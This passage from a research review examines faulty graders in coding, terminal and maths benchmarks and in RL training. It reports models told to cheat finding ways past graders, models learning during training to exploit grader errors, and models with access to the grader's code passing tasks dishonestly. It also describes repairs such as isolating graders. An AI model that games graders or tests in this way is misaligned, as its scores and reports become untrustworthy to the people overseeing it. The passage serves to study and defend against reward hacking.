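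| What Rajan checked | Told to cheat? | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Yes | 23 of 100 tasks |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Yes | 9 of 112 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Yes | 2 of 62 tasks |
| Training runs for SWE-agent-LM-32B | No | 60 of 873 runs |
| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | No | 12 of 1,344 passing runs |
| Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard | No | 4 of 142 passing runs |

The newer terminal benchmark looks much sounder than Terminal-Bench 2.0, but some of the difference is probably because Rajan's search was less thorough, using one attacking model where Zeng and colleagues used three. SWE-bench Pro V2 still has many faulty tasks after its maintainers spent 404 hours repairing it.

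The last three rows depend heavily on what counts as wrong. In the training runs, 60.7 per cent of the patches behaved differently from the reference on some input and 19.4 per cent on an input that the bug report describes, but a model reviewing the evidence classified only 6.9 per cent as wrong fixes. No person checked these verdicts. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, Rajan's figure is 0.9 per cent, while another auditing tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5 per cent of the passing runs it examined. Rajan notes that TestJack used different models, runs and rules for confirmation. But Rajan's own probes found a difference on a stated requirement in 542 of the 1,344 runs, or 40 per cent, so the gap between the two audits may come mainly from which differences each counts as making a fix wrong.

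### Correct work that fails

A grader can also reject correct work, as when a program that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this is the usual fault of rule-based checkers. At least 99 per cent of the mathematics answers they accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers in mathematics and 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers to general science questions. Language models used as judges tend to be too lenient. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones.

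Software tests can have this fault and the opposite one. Rajan cites an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that the tests for at least 59.4 per cent of them reject correct solutions.

If errors strike at random, their effect on a score is easy to calculate. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong attempts that pass and ρ₋ the share of correct attempts that fail. Then

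observed score = ρ₊ + J × true score, with J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, J is 0.7. A model that solves 60 per cent of tasks scores 52 per cent, and one that solves 30 per cent scores 31 per cent. The grader shrinks the real gap of 30 points to 21 but keeps the models in the right order. Errors that depend on the style of an answer are more likely to change the order, because a model that writes fractions may score below a weaker one that writes decimals.

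Tests added to block false passes often reject correct solutions. Rajan had a model write such tests, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9 per cent) rejected the reference fix.

Zeng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they automated repairs on 102 terminal tasks. One model, GPT-5.6-Luna, alternated between looking for ways past the grader and patching it, for up to 15 rounds. Without checks on the patches, the pass rate for honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 fell from 93.1 to 71.2 per cent. The full procedure reviews each patch, replays known correct solutions and has a model solve the task from scratch. With these checks, 91.2 per cent of honest attempts passed, and Opus 5's success rate when told to cheat fell from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, though it was still 63.1 per cent when Opus 5 could read the grader's code. In one task, a patched grader accepted all 11 stored solutions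 but rejected a new correct one, so even a good collection of solutions can fail to reveal that a grader rejects correct work.

### What a keyword rule can score

One easy way to look for faults is to run a program with no skill at the task. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 tasks in which a model reads the settings and logs of a broken training job, names the fault and corrects the settings. A program grades the answer, with partial credit for each part. On an early version, a keyword rule scored 1.000, the maximum, because extra information in the prompts revealed the answers, like the tinted floor in Signpost. A perfect score was therefore no evidence that a model could diagnose anything. After Sagtani and Garg repaired the prompts, the same rule scored 0.296, and GPT-4.1-mini, a mid-range model, scored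 0.676.

The repaired figure helps in interpreting other scores. Qwen2.5-3B, the small model that they went on to train, started at 0.309 on the hard tasks, which is about what the keyword rule gets (though perhaps on a different mix of tasks). Without that baseline, the score might look like a modest ability to diagnose faults. The rule serves the same purpose here as random networks in CartPole and fixed waves in simulated walking. A low baseline doesn't prove that the prompts are free of leaks, since a trained model may find a pattern that the rule doesn't check for.

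The same study shows that a sound grader doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will help. Worked solutions raised Qwen's score on the hard tasks to 0.828, but 60 steps of GRPO then brought no detectable improvement on the task types where Sagtani and Garg had expected one. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model hadn't mastered, its three test attempts earned identical scores. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the model kept making the same mistakes, which left GRPO few score differences to learn from within each group of attempts.

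### Do faulty graders harm training?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts by a factor J, so in theory they slow learning but don't prevent it as long as J is above zero. One experiment reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. The theory doesn't account for every result, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed.

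An error that the model can trigger at will is much more harmful. In another experiment, researchers built a grader that accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct grader.

Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, tested a natural case with a preregistered analysis. Zhang trained a model on short Python exercises whose tests let some wrong programs through. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. False passes didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to seek them out. This is good evidence that leaky tests can be harmless as a training reward, though using the same tests to score the model would have overstated its performance by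 about eight points.

Short exercises may be a favourable case because the model has little chance to explore its surroundings, and terminal tasks give it much more. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, reviewed about 15,000 synthetic terminal environments and found at least one fault, such as a weak grader or instructions that didn't match the tests, in more than 60 per cent. They then trained models on a filtered set containing fewer than 30 per cent of the environments. On average, reinforcement learning on this set improved scores by 106 per cent more on one terminal benchmark and 30 per cent more on another than training on the full collection did. For example, if the full collection had added 5 points on the first benchmark, the filtered set would have added about 10.

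That result suggests that faulty environments hold training back, but it can't be credited to better graders alone. Yao and colleagues also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice and penalised agents for repeating themselves without learning anything new. Either change could help even if the graders were already perfect.

A low rate of false passes isn't necessarily safe either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example runs, 1.2 per cent of which exploited the grader. Two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Rajan's 6.9 per cent is higher, but most wrong fixes in ordinary training data are probably honest mistakes, which may be less likely to teach a model to exploit the grader. Rajan also cites evidence that models which learn to exploit graders in coding environments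 later misbehave more widely. Zhang's experiment measured accuracy on held-out problems, which would not detect this wider misbehaviour.

### Improvement under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a study by Shao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi discuss, makes all such training results harder to interpret. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. One reward was a coin toss, which passes half of the wrong answers and fails half of the right ones, so J is zero and the model should learn nothing. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

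Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change the model, and this limit may favour habits the model already has. Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to suit these problems.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model.
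- Strong models may improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to Qwen, since later work found gains in other families and calculated that the effect of the update limit was too small to matter.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The contamination figures are striking, but contamination would explain high scores on MATH-500 better than it would explain why meaningless rewards lead to them.

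Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned from the environment. A researcher can check by training a second copy of the model with random rewards, a baseline similar to the keyword rule. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Much of the evidence that imperfect graders are harmless therefore comes from models that may improve without a useful grader.

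### The software around the model

The same model can also get very different scores in the same environment, depending on the software that connects the two. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests models in two setups, which its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The standard setup is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores in per cent.

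| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The score more than triples between low and maximum effort with the standard setup, but hardly changes with the adapted setup. The games and the model are the same in both columns, so the standard score must partly measure how well the model decides what to write down. Someone who saw only the standard results might conclude instead that the games demand a lot of reasoning. Stacking frames in Atari similarly determines how much of the past an agent can use.

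According to The Decoder, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping the reasoning and condensing the context. Comparing Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent would mislead readers because the setups differed; Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent.

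The same caution applies to newer scores. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score only with the adapted setup. The score is therefore comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent, not its 62.7 per cent.

The right setup depends on the question, as with the two uses of simulators. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models under identical conditions and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. It now reports both scores with labels.

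### Old faults and new ones

Leaked answers, rewards for the wrong behaviour and unreported settings all have close counterparts in games and simulated robots. False failures, where a correct solution is marked wrong, are mostly new, because an Atari game records hits and misses correctly even when its score rewards something other than what a researcher wanted.

Another new fault is that the agent may have access to the grader. An Atari agent controls only a joystick, while a terminal agent often works on the same computer that later checks its work. Zeng and colleagues therefore began their repairs by moving the grader to a separate workspace and copying over only the files it has to check. When Claude Opus 5 was told to cheat, this step alone cut its success rate from 69.9 to 30.1 per cent, and from 95.4 to 18.3 per cent when the model also had a guide to publicly known exploits. Most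 of the remaining ways to cheat depend on the grader checking too little, which is the older fault.

Language models also start with knowledge from earlier training, whereas most Atari agents start from random weights. Rajan notes that the attacker that returned the reference fix without being shown it may have memorized it, since the bug reports and fixes are public. Changing the task after training, which exposed the shortcuts in Pong, may also reveal memorization, because a memorized fix is of little use for a different bug.

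Software tasks have an advantage over most games because they usually come with a correct solution. Researchers can run any grader on that solution to look for false failures, and on damaged versions of it to look for false passes. Rajan spoiled the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on the results. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong. Models told to cheat had not found a way past any of those five, probably because they were looking for an easier way to pass, and a wrong answer is not always easier to produce.
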